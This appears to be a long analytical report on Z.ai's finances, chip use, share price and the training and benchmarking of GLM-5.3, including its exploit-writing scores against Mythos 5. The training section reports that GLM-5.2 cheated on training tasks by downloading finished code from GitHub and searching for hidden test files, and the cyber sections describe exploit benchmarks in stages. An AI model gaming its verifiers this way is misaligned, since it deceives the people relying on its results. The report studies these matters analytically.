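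American export controls keep Z.ai from planning its growth around the best American chips, and Chinese chips are now one of its main resources for inference. In the filing, Z.ai refers only to "persistent global supply constraints on compute" and lists dependence on outside computing suppliers, but not export controls, among its principal risks.

The effect of the export controls on Z.ai is hard to separate from that of a general shortage. Either could have led it to ration subscriptions and turn away most of the demand for GLM-5.2. Li reported that new financing had eased the shortage by September, which suggests that money was part of the problem too, since selling shares wouldn't get Z.ai an export licence. The controls may matter more for training. Z.ai's claims about large-scale use of Chinese chips concern inference, and it doesn't say which chips it used to train GLM-5.3. It did say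 that training for longer on the same base model was a better use of limited computing than adding parameters.

### Inference on Chinese chips

Z.ai says it runs inference at low cost on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. It first moved a very large volume of public traffic entirely to Chinese chips in August, with GLM-5.3-Flash, so the first-half accounts include little or no benefit from this.

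The main difficulty was memory. A chip has to read the model's active weights from memory for each new token, or for each batch of tokens it produces together. It also has to store intermediate results for all the earlier text. Chinese chips have less memory and read it more slowly, which becomes a serious problem when a customer sends a million tokens at once. Z.ai wrote software that makes the chips do more calculation so that they read less from memory, and sends more data between chips so that each has to store less.

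Z.ai also split the work among separate groups of chips, one to process images and other media, one to read the customer's text, and one to write the reply. Reading takes a lot of calculation because a chip can process many tokens at once, while writing depends more on memory speed because each token has to wait for the one before it. Z.ai can therefore add chips to whichever group is causing delays. An agent using GLM-5.3 helped Z.ai's engineers write and tune the software, which Z.ai says halved the development time for the basic routines.

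According to the filing, these changes tripled performance on the same hardware compared with the first working version. Elsewhere in it, Z.ai calls this a 300% improvement, which would strictly be a fourfold increase. Both figures compare the system with Z.ai's own early software, so they don't show how it would perform against a competitor's.

Z.ai also says that the Chinese chips now offer about the same value for money in coding work as mainstream imported ones. If so, the savings must come mainly from better software, smaller models and fewer idle machines rather than from cheaper chips.

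There is some outside evidence for the scale of the service, but not for its cost. GLM-5.3-Flash processed 62 trillion tokens in its six-day anonymous test on outside platforms. That is about 120 million tokens a second, or 1,200 a second per chip if Z.ai used 100,000 chips. Much of that would have been repeated input, which takes far less computation than new text. The traffic shows that Z.ai could serve a model on a very large scale, but outside platforms can't tell how many chips it used or what they cost. A headline linked in 李's report quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that the deployment was another test for the American chipmaker Nvidia's competitive advantage. That is an opinion about the market and doesn't confirm Z.ai's figures.

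Xiao warned analysts against counting chips instead of "effective" computing power, meaning chips that a company has installed, can keep running reliably and turns into useful tokens. He said the question for Chinese chips had changed from whether they work to whether they are economical. By that standard, investors can learn little from the figure of 100,000 chips unless Z.ai also publishes how much work they do and at what price.

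### The 80% fall in cost per token

Z.ai says its inference cost per token fell by 80% from the start of the year to the end of August. Its total bill still rose steeply because customers used many more tokens. If the cost per token falls to a fifth and use rises fortyfold, the bill is eight times as large.

The margins allow a rough check of the claim. In 2025, direct costs were about 81% of API revenue. If the cost per token then fell by 80%, and average revenue per token fell by the roughly 40% that the growth figures imply, direct costs would have been only about 27% of API revenue by August, leaving a margin of around 73%. Z.ai reported 24.6% for January to June.

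The claim could still be true. Most of the saving may have come in July and August, or the 80% may apply to only part of Z.ai's traffic. Direct costs can also include more than inference. But a saving of that size across the whole platform should push the API margin far above 25% in the second half of the year. If the margin stays near its first-half level, either the saving was narrower than the claim suggests or Z.ai passed it on to customers through lower prices.

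GLM-5.3-Flash makes the second outcome quite likely. Its price is a tenth of GLM-5.2's, but it needs a little under half as much basic computation per token, because it uses 18 billion parameters for each token instead of 40 billion. To earn the same margin, Z.ai has to cut other costs too, for example by making long texts cheaper to process. AIX财经 similarly says that costs have to fall as use shifts to cheaper models for the extra use to raise gross profit.

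Z.ai also measures efficiency by API revenue per yuan spent on computing, including both training and inference. It reports that this ratio rose about 14-fold in a year. API revenue rose 28-fold, so spending on computing must have roughly doubled. The increase in the ratio looks so large because it started close to zero. If all research spending had gone on computing, Z.ai would have earned about 0.02 yuan of API revenue per yuan of computing in the first half of 2025 and 0.30 yuan a year later. The true figures are somewhat higher because some research money pays for staff, but Z.ai probably still spends considerably more on computing than it earns from its API.

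### The listing, the loans and the July placing

Caixin's *Zhipu Revenue Rises Nearly 400% as Cloud Business Gains Ground* (2026) presents the results as a sign of both fast commercialisation and the heavy capital needs of China's AI industry. Z.ai had 3.99 billion yuan in cash at the end of June, up 1.73 billion from six months earlier, and all of the increase came from outside funding. According to AIX财经, the listing raised about HK$4.9 billion (roughly 4.2 billion yuan) after costs, and Z.ai had used more than 93% of it by the end of June. Its bank loans also rose by 1.54 billion yuan, to 2.22 billion.

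The two sources combined, minus the increase in cash, give an outflow of about 4 billion yuan in six months, nearly twice the net loss. Much of the difference went into the prepayments for computing. Customers also owed Z.ai 480 million yuan more than in December, mostly on invoices less than three months old, which is normal for a company whose sales are rising quickly. At that rate of outflow, the cash left at the end of June would have lasted about half a year.

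In July Z.ai removed that worry by selling 19.78 million new shares to professional investors at HK$1,588 each. The placing, a share sale not open to the general public, raised HK$31.4 billion (27.2 billion yuan). In its January listing, Z.ai had sold more than twice as many shares at HK$116.20 each, for about HK$5 billion. The July shares added only 4.4% to the total, so existing shareholders gave up little of their stake in the company.

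Z.ai agreed the placing on 9 July and completed it on 13 July. That day Jiang (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*, described the company as putting artificial general intelligence (AGI) ahead of quick profits. The new money would last almost four years at Z.ai's first-half rate of spending, but the company will probably spend faster. It is already training a larger base model, and 李 reports that the money is for training, computing infrastructure and product development.

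### The share price

The table gives the share price at several points and the company's total value at each price. Each value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares in the filing, assuming that number didn't change after July.

| Date | Share price | Approximate value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January, listing | HK$116.20 | HK$52 billion |
| 22 June, peak during trading | HK$2,980 | HK$1,330 billion |
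| 13 July, placing | HK$1,588 | HK$740 billion |
| 17 July, during trading | HK$1,186 | HK$552 billion |
| 31 August, close | HK$1,195 | HK$556 billion |
| 13 November, during trading | HK$412.20 | HK$192 billion |

Part of the rise to the June peak came on Monday 15 June, when the shares closed more than 32% higher, according to a headline listed with 马 (2026), *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%*. It was the first trading day after the US government's order on Anthropic's models and the release of GLM-5.2, so investors were reacting to both at once and the price can't show which mattered more. A week later the company was worth roughly 320 times its end-of-June annualised revenue.

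Z.ai's shares fell by 23% on 17 July after Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, according to the Thai news report *หุ้น Zhipu AI ดิ่ง 23%* (อินโฟเควสท์, 2026). Moonshot called the 2.8-trillion-parameter model the largest open-weight model in the world. The fall left the shares a quarter below the price investors had paid in the placing, which had closed four days earlier.

When Z.ai published its results, its shares had fallen 60% from their peak but were still worth more than ten times the listing price. The company was valued at about 45 times its annualised August revenue. Yicai had attributed the August fall in Z.ai's and MiniMax's shares to a shrinking scarcity premium. Investors had at first paid extra for shares in Chinese model developers because there were very few to choose from. They would pay less as more became available, even if Z.ai's business did well.

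AI shares then fell widely in the autumn. Z.ai and MiniMax each lost more than 10% on 15 October, and 东方财富网's *智谱(02513)盘中跌超10% 成交额超32亿港元* (2026) gives a Z.ai share price of HK$412.20 during trading on 13 November. Unless Z.ai had split its shares, that was 65% below the August close and 74% below the placing price, though still three and a half times the listing price. At HK$412.20 the shares sold in July would have raised about HK$8 billion instead of HK$31 billion, so the timing of the sale greatly benefited Z.ai at the expense of its new shareholders.

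The shares partly recovered from late November, after Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.4. *智谱盘中涨超10% 德银首予“买入”评级* (窦, 2026) reports that they rose by more than 10% during trading on 1 December, when Deutsche Bank began covering the company with a "buy" rating. *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports a 20% gain on the morning of 4 December, but *港股收评：恒生指数跌1.17% 恒生科技指数跌1.38%* (证券时报) puts the gain at the close at just over 2%. Because the price moves this much, its level on any one day is weak evidence of what the business is worth.

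### Whether growth can pay for the research

AIX财经 accepts that Z.ai has found a real market and now earns a gross profit on its API. But it argues that the company as a whole has yet to benefit from scale, because its operating and adjusted losses are both still growing. It wants to see the API margin rise further and the adjusted loss begin to shrink. The Chinese business site Huxiu carried the analysis with a note that the views were not its own.

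Z.ai's management replies that price per token is the wrong measure, because customers pay for the finished task. Chairman Liu Debing expects prices for existing abilities to fall, so Z.ai would make money by moving to harder tasks before the price of the old ones collapses, while its own costs fall.

First-half results support the part about prices, since Z.ai charged more and still had more demand than it could serve. They give less support to the part about costs, because the API margin improved little after 2025. Liu also told analysts that competitors soon catch up with the leader on any single ranking. That makes research spending look more like a permanent cost of staying in business than a temporary investment. Mo and Baptista name Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot among the rivals, and Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for their models out of other businesses.

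Based on its first-half accounts, Z.ai would need roughly $2.9 billion of API revenue a year to break even. It spent 2.41 billion yuan on research, selling and administration in the half, and with an API margin of 24.6%, it would need about 9.6 billion yuan of API revenue every six months to cover that. The yearly total is just below the $3.0 billion of annualised revenue that Z.ai forecasts for the end of 2026. With a margin of 50%, it would need only $1.4 billion a year, less than the annualised revenue it reported for August.

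Both estimates assume that Z.ai stops increasing its research spending, but it has just raised 27 billion yuan to increase it further. If research spending doubled and the margin stayed at 24.6%, the company would need about $5.4 billion a year in revenue.

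## How GLM-5.3 was trained

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training. The two models share the same base model, which largely determines what they cost to run.

### The base model

The published files contain about 753 billion parameters, while Z.ai usually gives a total of 744 billion for this design. The difference is close to the size of one layer, and probably comes from an extra layer that predicts several tokens ahead. The main model then checks those tokens all at once to save time.

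GLM-5.3 is a mixture of experts: most of its parameters sit in small separate networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. SemiAnalysis lists 78 layers in GLM-5.2's configuration file, 75 of them with 256 experts each. In each of those 75 layers, the model picks eight experts for a token and adds a ninth that processes every token, so only 40 billion parameters, or 5% of the total, are active for any one token. At roughly two operations per active parameter, a token takes about 80 billion operations, instead of the 1.5 trillion it would take if all of them were active. All 753 billion parameters still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different experts, and at two bytes each they fill about 1.5 terabytes.

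The other step that takes a lot of computation is attention, in which the model draws on earlier text to produce the next token. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times the computation. GLM-5.3 can handle about a million tokens at once, five times as many as GLM-5.1. That is enough for a large codebase or the record of a long task, but ordinary attention would require an extremely large amount of computation at that length.

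*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the first model in this family, describes how Z.ai reduced the computation needed for attention by adopting sparse attention from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A small component called an indexer quickly scores every earlier token, and full attention then covers only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. In a text of a million tokens, that is about one in 500.

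The indexer still has to score every earlier token, and in GLM-5 it did so separately in every layer. *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers shared 70% to 100% of their selected tokens, so the researchers let most layers reuse an earlier layer's selection. On a 30-billion-parameter test model, removing three-quarters of the indexers cut the time to read 200,000 tokens from 19.5 to 10.7 seconds. Quality barely changed if the researchers chose carefully which indexers to keep, or trained the model with sharing in place. When they kept every fourth indexer in an already trained model, its average score on long texts fell from 50.2 to 43.0.

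Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 with one indexer for every four layers. It says this cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context of a million tokens. The configuration file allows a rough check. An indexer has 32 parts, each of which compares 128 numbers for every earlier token, so for one new token it needs

32 × 128 × 2 × 1,048,576 ≈ 8.6 billion operations.

For a token at the end of a million-token text, the indexers across all 78 layers need about 670 billion operations, and the rest of the model needs about 100 billion. Keeping a quarter of the indexers lowers the total from about 770 billion to 270 billion, which matches Z.ai's figure. That is still about three times as much computation as a token in a short text takes.

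Sharing also slightly reduces accuracy. *LatentIndex* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative in which layers share compressed data but each makes its own selection. This alternative captured up to 3.28 percentage points more of the attention that mattered.

Attention that needs less compute also helps with training, because reinforcement learning requires the model to produce a huge number of practice attempts. Baseten, which hosts the model, cites speed-ups of up to 1.82 times in *GLM 5.3*, but these come from the small test model. On GLM-5 itself, Bai and colleagues measured a speed-up of at least 1.3 times for texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

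### Building tasks and checking the answers

Training a model on long jobs requires many tasks that computers can set up, run and mark without human help. Z.ai built more than 10,000 such tasks for GLM-5 from real software projects. It started with reported problems and the changes that fixed them, then identified tests that failed before each fix and passed afterwards. A model could then practise by writing its own fix and running the same tests.

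According to Z.ai's developer guide, *GLM-5.3*, the company trained the model on longer tasks, some of which would take an experienced engineer several days. In one example, the model gets access to computing clusters, documentation, code and earlier experiment results. It must find what is slowing a training system and make the system measurably faster without introducing errors.

Z.ai couldn't write enough of these tasks by hand, so it had AI agents collect patterns from real work and turn them into tasks. Another agent then attempted each task to check that it was solvable, because an impossible task gives the model no successful attempts to learn from.

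Each task also needs a verifier, a program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For some tasks, Z.ai generated the verifier automatically, without access to the reference solution. This presumably makes the verifier less likely to accept only answers that resemble that solution. Z.ai used each verifier only if, in tests, it accepted a correct solution and rejected both an untouched task and an unfinished one.

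A verifier can pass those checks and still have loopholes. The reward is all or nothing, so a model that exploits a loophole gets the same reward as one that does the work, and training then reinforces the exploit. This was a known problem with GLM-5.2, which cheated in training more often than its predecessor. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 downloaded finished code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and searched the computer for hidden test files. Z.ai added a filter that flags suspicious actions by fixed rules and then has a language model judge them. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai also found and closed loopholes using records of the model's attempts at tasks. People still do a meaningful part of this work.

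### Learning from one attempt at a time

Earlier GLM models made several attempts at each task, and training made the model more likely to repeat the attempts that beat the group's average. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average reward is 0.25, so the success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. On long tasks, this wastes time because the whole group has to wait for its slowest attempt. The model keeps changing during the wait, so the finished attempts go out of date.

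*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) describes the method that Z.ai used for GLM-5.2 and kept for GLM-5.3. The model makes one attempt per task, and training uses each attempt as soon as it is finished. A second network, the value model, predicts the final reward from the work done so far, and this prediction replaces the group average. If the value model predicts 0.25 and the attempt succeeds, for a reward of 1, the result is 0.75 better than expected. The value model makes a new prediction at every token, so training can give more credit to the steps that improved the chance of success. It is updated twice for each update of the main model to keep its predictions current.

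The method is asynchronous, meaning that some chips produce attempts while others train the model. An attempt may therefore come partly from older versions of the model. To limit the damage, the method calculates a ratio for each token:

r = probability under the current model ÷ probability when the model wrote it

Training ignores any token whose ratio falls outside a set range, which was 0.2 to 4 in the coding experiments. A token whose probability was 10% when the model wrote it and is 50% now has a ratio of 5, so training ignores it.

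Hou and colleagues tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 23.0% to 29.8%. Group-based training with the same token filter reached 27.0%, so judging each attempt on its own added 2.8 points. They warn that their conclusions may not carry over to smaller models or shorter tasks, and they give no such comparison for a model as large as GLM-5.3.

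Outsiders can't easily repeat the work because Z.ai's value model is not public. *Li²SAO* (2026) tested a version without that pretrained value model and found that it did better than group-based training on agent tasks but worse on single-turn reasoning.

When an attempt is too long even for a million-token window, the model replaces the earlier history with a summary and continues, which Z.ai calls compaction. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* explains that splitting attempts this way made group averages hard to calculate, which was another reason to use a value model.

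Sparse attention also made training harder, because the copy of the model that produces attempts and the copy being trained have to select the same 2,048 tokens. Otherwise, training corrects choices the model never made. When Z.ai used fast selection software whose results varied slightly between runs, GLM-5's performance collapsed after a few training steps. The company switched to a slower routine that always gives the same result.

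Training for one skill can also weaken another. Baseten describes a stage in which several teacher models, each strong in one field, rate GLM-5.3's own answers token by token, and GLM-5.3 learns to match their ratings. GLM-5's teachers were versions of the model saved at earlier stages of training.

### What Z.ai has not disclosed

Z.ai hasn't published a separate technical report on GLM-5.3. On the model card, it asks researchers to cite the GLM-5 report from February, which describes the older group-based method. The company announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing GLM-5.2, but it hasn't disclosed how long the extra training took, how much computing it used or how many tasks it involved. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, says Z.ai hasn't disclosed the new training data or the model's knowledge cutoff either.

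Z.ai trained the GLM-5 base on 28.5 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate of six per active parameter per token. Reusing a base avoids repeating computation on that scale, but nobody outside the company knows how much of the saving was offset by the longer post-training.

Z.ai also hasn't tested its explanation by removing one ingredient at a time. The gains could come mainly from more tasks, better tasks or more computing.

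Some observers suspect that distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, contributed to GLM-5.3. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis in an AI newsletter, argues that this was a minor factor, because a company can't copy training tasks or the systems to run them from another model's answers. That seems right for the long coding tasks, though it doesn't rule out some distillation elsewhere. Z.ai did use American models to help select problems for GLM-5, keeping those that its previous model usually failed but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could solve. The newsletter also reports that American data companies are selling training tasks to Chinese developers, but says the size of this trade is uncertain.

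### Whether the hacking skill is "emergent"

Z.ai describes GLM-5.3's skill at attacking software as an "emergent cyber capability". Researchers often use "emergent" for an ability that appears without direct training as a model gets larger or trains for longer. The word doesn't fit the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities, because Z.ai deliberately added data and tasks for that. But the skill grew faster than the company expected, and the model unexpectedly began to plan complete attacks with several stages.

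Z.ai's claim that progress was fastest on writing exploits depends on how progress is measured. Its evidence is that scores on two exploit tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, more than doubled, while the score for finding vulnerabilities, on CyberGym, rose only from 77.2% to 84.5%. But a score of 77.2% can't double. The model closed about a third of the remaining gap to a perfect score on CyberGym, 40% on ExploitBench and only about a tenth on ExploitGym.

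Learning to find flaws could plausibly make a model somewhat better at exploiting them. A model often has to crash a program to prove that a vulnerability is real, and many exploits start with a crash. GLM-5.3's ordinary coding tasks also trained it in the long planning and debugging that writing an exploit takes.

But Z.ai may also have trained the skill directly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that the company didn't intend the jump in exploit scores, yet attributes it to "available rewards for exploiting vulnerabilities". If the training tasks gave such rewards, the model learned to write exploits by practising, whatever Z.ai intended. Z.ai's own account mentions only tasks for finding vulnerabilities.

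The best way to settle this would be for Z.ai to repeat the training from the same base, once with no security tasks and once with tasks for finding vulnerabilities but none that reward an exploit. If exploit scores rose just as much without any security tasks, general coding practice would explain the gain. If they rose only when the model practised finding vulnerabilities, that would be good evidence that this practice transfers to exploits. If they rose in neither run, the released model must have learned from practising exploits directly.

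An easier step would be for Z.ai to publish what each security verifier rewarded and whether any of the security flaws used in the tests also appeared in training. Outsiders can try the downloadable model on flaws that became public after its release. If it succeeded, that would show it hadn't memorised those exploits, but it could still have been trained to write similar ones.

The answer matters for safety because, if the skill transfers from finding bugs, training a model to find them better will also make it better at writing exploits, even if the training includes no exploits. Leaving exploits out would help if the skill came from direct practice.

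### Coding and general scores

Z.ai ran some of the main tests, and outside organisations ran others. The last column gives the highest score for another company's model in the published comparisons.

| Test | Run by | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Z.ai | 4.6% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| Z.ai Code Bench | Z.ai | 23.4% | 34.5% | 39.5% |
| FrontierSWE | Proximal | 67.5% | 78.1% | 88.2% |
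| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | 53 | 60 | 63 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Artificial Analysis | 1,508 | 1,769 | 1,743 |

The largest jump is on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests long tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. On the easier version 2.1, GLM-5.3 scored 88.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 81.0%, but part of that gain comes from running GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, where GLM-5.2 had scored 82.7%.

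Z.ai bases its claim of a 50% improvement in coding on Z.ai Code Bench, where the score rose by 11.1 percentage points, a 47% increase. Z.ai keeps the tasks private, so other companies can't train on them, but outsiders can't check the results either.

FrontierSWE is stronger evidence because an outside party, Proximal, ran it. Its "dominance" score is relative to the other models in the test. GLM-5.2's score fell from 74.4% in June to 67.5% in August, presumably because stronger models had joined. KrASIA gives GLM-5.3 an average rank of 4.50, against 2.88 for Anthropic's Fable 5, and concludes that Z.ai's model is becoming more competitive but isn't better in every area.

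GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3, the best open-weight model at the time, on Artificial Analysis's index and came within three points of Claude Opus 5. It cost $0.68 per task, compared with $0.44 for GLM-5.2 and $2.34 for Opus 5. Z.ai charges the same price per token for both GLM models, so GLM-5.3 must have used more tokens per task. It used fewer output tokens than GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's own Code Bench, about 75,000 instead of 96,000, but that reduction doesn't seem to apply to work in general.

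GLM-5.3 also did very well on GDPval-AA, which compares models on professional work from 44 occupations. It scored 261 points higher than GLM-5.2, so on the usual scale for such ratings it should win about four in five comparisons with GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.3's factual knowledge improved much less. The model scored 91.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with the 91.2% Z.ai had reported for GLM-5.2. Interconnects says GLM-5.3 can be expected to be narrower than its leading American rivals, partly because Z.ai can concentrate on the most valuable uses. It also says Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public tests because they affect its share price. But it says the scores are real, and that Z.ai also keeps up because it probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months.

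Co-founder Tang Jie credited post-training on the same base for GLM-5.3's gains and described the model as "built to code". This leaves Z.ai open to the criticism that it only improves an old model. The coding results support the company's argument that longer training was the best use of its limited computing power, at least for a model whose base still had room to improve. The small gain in science knowledge suggests that post-training can't replace a better base for everything.

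## What Z.ai's comparison with Mythos measured

Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5 on three public tests. In CyberGym a model has to trigger known flaws, while in ExploitBench and ExploitGym it has to turn known flaws into exploits. The table gives the scores from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol included for comparison.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
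|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5 on CyberGym and far behind it on the other two benchmarks. Z.ai claimed to be close only at finding vulnerabilities, so the exploit scores don't contradict the claim.

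### Where the Mythos scores came from

On its model card, Z.ai labels the column of Anthropic's scores "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", which would mean that Fable 5's filters were on and Claude Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests. But Baptista and Chen, who covered the launch for Reuters, attribute the same scores to Mythos 5.

The scores suggest that Baptista and Chen are right. Opus 4.8 scored 40.0% on ExploitBench and solved 80 ExploitGym tasks in two hours. With its filters on, Fable 5 would have forwarded most exploit requests to Opus 4.8, so it should have scored about the same. The scores in the column are roughly twice as high, at 78.0% and 181 tasks, so they almost certainly come from the model without its cybersecurity safeguards, which is how Baptista and Chen describe Mythos 5. Jessie (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity*, a blog post for the API reseller EvoLink, also reports that Z.ai's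 benchmark table used the name Mythos 5. The heading on the model card probably describes the coding and general tests in the same column.

Z.ai doesn't give a source for Anthropic's scores. Its notes on the three security tests describe runs of only GLM-5.3 and, for ExploitGym, the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The Mythos figures therefore probably come from Anthropic's publications. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on another family of cyber models, also uses developers' own CyberGym scores for closed models and runs only the open ones.

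### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a test built from 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz service found them by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs. All the flaws became public between January 2017 and April 2025, and developers have since repaired them.

In the main version of the test, the model gets a program's source code from before the flaw was repaired and a short description of the flaw. The descriptions have a median length of 24 words and give some idea of where the flaw is and what causes it. The model has to write an input that makes the program crash because of that flaw. This can take a lot of searching, since half of the projects have more than 387,000 lines of code.

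A computer then runs the input on the versions of the program from just before and just after the repair. Both versions contain extra checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. The input has to set off these checks in the old version but not in the new one, which shows that it triggers the flaw the developers repaired. Neither a person nor another AI model has to judge the answer, so the score is hard to dispute. However, CyberGym covers only memory errors, mostly in programs written in C and C++, and doesn't test for weak cryptography or mistakes in a program's logic.

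The best model in the 2025 paper solved 22% of the tasks it tried. Z.ai's models have improved quickly since then. The technology company noze, in its article *GLM-5.3*, lists CyberGym's public scores as 23.5% for GLM-4.7, 43.2% for GLM-5 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1. On Z.ai's model card, four models from four companies, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro, score between 83.3% and 84.5%. Mythos 5 solved almost twice as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.3, but their CyberGym scores are now too close to distinguish them.

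#### Whether ten tasks make a difference

GLM-5.3's lead of 0.7 percentage points is about ten tasks out of 1,507. One way to judge such a lead is to treat the tasks as a random sample of similar flaws and ask how much the score would vary from sample to sample. For a score p on n tasks, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.845 × 0.155 ÷ 1,507) ≈ 0.0093

This formula gives a standard error of 0.93 percentage points for GLM-5.3 and 0.95 for Mythos 5. The standard error of the difference is √(0.93² + 0.95²), or about 1.3 points, almost twice the 0.7-point lead. Two equally good models would differ by at least 0.7 points about 60% of the time.

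The calculation assumes that success on one task is independent of success on the others. But ten projects supply 38% of the tasks, and a model that has worked out one project's file format will probably solve several of that project's tasks. The true error is therefore larger than the calculated error.

It also assumes that the two models' results are independent, but both models attempted the same tasks and probably failed many of the same hard ones, which makes the error of the difference smaller. Only tasks that exactly one model solved affect the comparison. A ten-task lead would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if there were no more than about 28 such tasks. Each model failed roughly 240 tasks, so they would have to have failed almost exactly the same ones. That is hard to believe of two models from different companies, particularly as Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 only once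 and with some randomness in its output.

Z.ai may have published two different scores. Jessie found 83.5% in the company's Chinese documentation, while its benchmark table lists 84.5%. The lower score would put GLM-5.3 just behind Mythos 5. Either way, the two models are about equal on this test, and one run each is not enough to rank them.

#### How much the set-up matters

Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting inside Claude Code. To stop the model from looking up the repair, Z.ai sensibly turned off web search, removed the project's version history, and allowed tool downloads only from a few approved sites.

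Z.ai also set no time limit. That is reasonable for finding out what a model can do at all, but a model that takes ten hours to finish a task gets the same credit as one that takes ten minutes. GLM-5.3 had an advantage if Anthropic limited the time for Mythos 5, though Mythos 5 also had one if Anthropic used software that suited its own model better.

The Chinese security company NSFOCUS has shown how much the software around a model can change its score. The company's system gives the model instructions for particular kinds of flaw, makes it confirm its ideas with a debugger, and accepts an answer only after it passes five checks. With this system, GLM-5.2 scored 93.6% and GLM-5.3 95.0%.

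The system added 16 points to GLM-5.2's score, while replacing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 added only 1.4. With the system, even GLM-5.2 scored almost ten points above the published figure for Mythos 5, though it scored far below Mythos 5 on the exploit tests. NSFOCUS has an interest in showing that its system works and is one of Z.ai's partners in finding vulnerabilities. But even if its figures are somewhat too high, differences in software could easily change scores by more than the 0.7-point gap.

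### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets after triggering a flaw. It uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript in web pages. For each vulnerability, the model gets a short description and the code change that fixed it. Chrome's usual defences for V8 stay on.

Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 steps in five stages, and a program checks each step. They tested earlier models from both companies. For each stage, the table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model completed at least one step on.

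| Stage | Steps | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 38 |
| Trigger the flaw | 3 | 37 | 13 |
| Gain some control inside V8's protected memory area | 4 | 35 | 3 |
| Gain control outside that area | 5 | 21 | 0 |
| Take over the program | 2 | 18 | 0 |

Each model gets three attempts at a flaw, of up to 300 turns each, and receives credit for every step it completes in at least one attempt. The result therefore shows a model's best performance more than its reliability. Z.ai followed these rules and reported the average share of steps completed.

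Z.ai's model card gives only the average, so GLM-5.3 could have earned its 54.4% without finishing a single exploit. A model that completed the first three stages for every flaw and nothing further would have nine steps out of 16, or 56%, if all steps count equally. GLM-5.3 probably did finish some exploits, since Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, later found for Anthropic that it can build complete ones.

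Mythos 5's 78.0% corresponds to about 12.5 steps per flaw. On the same assumption, the model must have got beyond V8's protected memory area for at least half of the flaws.

Chance matters more here than on CyberGym because there are only 41 flaws. The standard error of the difference could be as high as ten percentage points, but the gap is 23.6 points. The software used to run the models also seems unlikely to explain the gap. When Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own coding program instead of their standard one, it reached the third stage on 20 flaws instead of 13. But it completed the last step, running its own code, on only one flaw instead of none. Mythos Preview did so on 18 flaws in the standard program.

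The scores also leave out cost. An average attempt cost about $204 with Mythos Preview and $6.49 with GLM-5.1, so a user could have made 31 attempts with GLM-5.1 for the price of one with Mythos. Repeated attempts are useful if a cheap model sometimes succeeds, but they are little help if it always gets stuck at the same stage.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) counts only finished exploits. Its 898 tasks come from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The co-authors include researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though the academic members of the team designed the test. The model starts with a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, whereas in CyberGym it has to produce that input itself.

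To succeed, the model has to retrieve a secret code that it could reach only by running its own instructions with privileges it shouldn't have. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt to check that the model used the intended flaw. This check matters because programs often contain other flaws that are easier to exploit. GLM-5.1 retrieved the code in 11 tasks but used the intended flaw in only four. (noze wrongly attributes this problem to ExploitBench, which has no such judge.)

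GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours, 58% as many as Mythos 5. With six hours, it solved 130, or 53% as many. The gap widened because Mythos 5 solved 66 more tasks with the extra time, while GLM-5.3 solved 25 more. GLM-5.3 solved fewer tasks in six hours than Mythos 5 did in two. Wang, Schiller and colleagues saw a similar contrast between two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after half an hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

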